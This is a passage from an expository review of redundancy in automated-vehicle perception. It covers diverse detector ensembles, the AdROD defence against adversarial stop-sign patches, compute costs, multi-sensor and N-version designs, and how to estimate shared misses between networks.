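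They applied the measures to detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, varying both the models and the cameras on the vehicle. They report that the measures helped them choose complementary detectors and a suitable voting rule, and that comparing pairs helped them build sets of three. This could save much work, since ten detectors form 45 pairs but 120 triples. Their description of an ideal system as having high coverage and low certainty is harder to accept, because if two systems have the same coverage, the members of the one with lower certainty make more mistakes for the fusion rule to sort out.

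### AdROD and detectors that read different images

An adversarial patch is a severe test of diversity, because an attacker can design it to make several detectors fail at once. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an ensemble designed to resist patches that hide real objects from detectors, such as a pattern stuck to a stop sign. It starts from one pretrained detector and uses a small additional network to turn random numbers into slight changes to the detector's parameters, producing ten variants. The system can generate new variants for every frame, so an attacker never has the exact networks that will process the image.

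Its developers first tried to make the variants differ only in their parameters, using a loss that penalises correlation between the parameters. They then also scrambled the image differently for each variant. The software divides the image into 4 × 4 pixel blocks and reorders the pixels within each block, and each variant is trained on its own pixel order. The table shows how often the patches on stop signs succeeded, and the mean average precision on ordinary images at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

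| System | Successful attacks | Precision on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, no defence | 72.8% | 56.2 |
| Variants with different parameters | 61.3% | 54.4 |
| Variants with different pixel orders | 49.8% | 47.6 |
| Variants with both | 19.5% | 42.4 |
| Variants with both, selective fusion | 19.5% | 54.1 |

Different parameters alone lowered the attack success rate by only about 11 percentage points, consistent with the general finding that networks with different parameters can still make the same errors. Scrambled images were more effective, probably because a patch that works on one pixel order works less well on another. However, scrambling images for the original detector without retraining it raised the attack success rate to 83.4%, so scrambling alone is not a defence.

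The first four rows of the table use the affirmative rule or a single detector. The combined system lost almost 14 points of ordinary precision, partly through false detections. Selective fusion recovered most of this, reducing the loss to 2.1 points. It keeps confident detections, adds the few uncertain ones on which the variants disagree most, and merges the result with the original detector's output. Disagreement was useful in this case because a patch rarely suppresses all variants equally, whereas the variants tend to respond similarly to ordinary false detections.

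The defence also held up fairly well against an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers, who succeeded at most 25.7% of the time. Outdoors, a printed patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, while attacks on AdROD succeeded in 2.5% of frames on average over the whole approach. On recordings from another team's moving vehicle, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 76% to 31% for one patch and from 72% to 22% for another, so the outdoor test alone would have made it look too effective.

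These results do not show that the variants find more pedestrians in ordinary images, where AdROD found 50.8% of the labelled objects and the single detector found 51.5%. With this fusion rule, the ten diverse detectors protected strongly against a particular kind of attack but did not reduce misses on ordinary images.

### Computing cost and delay

Ten variants also take far longer to run than one detector. In Wu and colleagues' tests on an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles, the single detector processed 66.9 frames per second and the ten variants processed 5.4. A car travelling at 40 km/h moves 17 centimetres between frames with the single detector and about 2 metres with the ten variants. Separate processors could run the variants in parallel, but they would add cost and power consumption, and the fusion software would still have to wait for the slowest variant.

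AdROD's second, on-demand mode runs only the original detector until a tracked object disappears abruptly and stays lost for three frames. The system then runs variants one after another until one finds the object again. This mode processed 68.7 frames per second in normal operation and 13.9 on average under attack, which meets a commonly used limit of 100 milliseconds per frame. In simulated approaches to a stop sign, neither mode missed a stop at up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the continuous mode still missed none, but the on-demand mode occasionally missed one because it had too few frames to establish a track.

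The saving is possible only if the single detector has detected the object at least once. An on-demand ensemble would not have helped the man in the wheelchair, because the detector never detected him. For shared insufficiencies of this kind, the additional networks have to run all the time.

### Different sensors

Networks that each use a different sensor (camera, laser scanner or radar) are more likely to fail independently than networks that share one camera. Darkness, for example, affects the camera much more than the laser scanner. Gottschalk and colleagues' results with different views suggest the same, but the researchers caution that these results do not apply directly to physically different sensors.

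*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) notes that a backup sensor can compensate for a defective one, but not for a semantic shift, in which a familiar kind of object has unfamiliar properties. For example, if neither the camera data nor the laser data used in training contained an overturned truck, both networks may fail to recognise one, even if both sensors work well.

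Bloomfield and colleagues ran into practical difficulties on a converted golf cart that measured distances with both a stereo camera and a laser scanner. Two sensors that disagree can't be settled by majority, so the team trusted the laser scanner more and used the camera as a check. This arrangement fails when the scanner is wrong and the camera is right. The scanner also had to cover the camera's blind spot, but in a test room it failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. The problem had not appeared in the team's simulator, so correlations measured only in simulation, including those between simulated cameras, may be too low.

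Redundancy works better against hardware faults. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) lists transient hardware faults, malicious attacks and distribution shift among the threats that several versions should counter. A flipped bit in one computer does not usually affect another, so even two identical networks on separate computers can guard against such faults. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) adds rejuvenation, which restores a network to its original state, to keep a healthy majority of the networks running under persistent threats. Rejuvenation can undo damage, but it does not remove the insufficiencies that the network had after training.

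### Measuring the overlap instead of assuming it away

Bloomfield and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety consultancy Adelard, advise developers not to assume that failures are independent and to estimate their correlation from experiments where possible. They still firmly favour diversity, and recommend sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels, different training data, models and software tools, and separate development and test teams. Developers should weigh the benefits of diversity against the added complexity and the extra points where someone could attack the system.

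The two recommendations are compatible because a second network can be useful even when its failures are far from independent of the first's. The ten- to hundredfold gains from diverse software support this, although Gottschalk and colleagues' networks achieved much smaller gains. Ferreira and colleagues list ensembles and multi-sensor perception among the possible ways to detect errors, but find the experimental results too contradictory to conclude definitively how well such methods work. Developers therefore have to measure the benefit for the specific networks they use.

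Measuring how many of one network's misses a second network shares takes much less data than proving that the two fail independently. Suppose network A misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. In a set of 300,000 labelled pedestrians, A will miss about 300. If network B misses 75 of these, it shares 25% of A's misses, and with 95% confidence the true share is below about 29%. If the car reacts when either network detects a pedestrian, adding B reduces the misses from 1,000 per million pedestrians to about 250. If B had the same miss rate as A and the two failed independently, there would be 1 miss per million. The developer has good reason to install B, but a safety case that assumed independence would understate the number of missed pedestrians by a factor of 250.

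The average can also hide scenes in which B hardly helps. If 20 of A's 300 misses are wheelchair users at dusk and B misses 18 of them, B detects only 10% of that group, compared with 80% of A's other misses. The developer should count shared misses separately for each type of scene and collect more examples where both networks fail.
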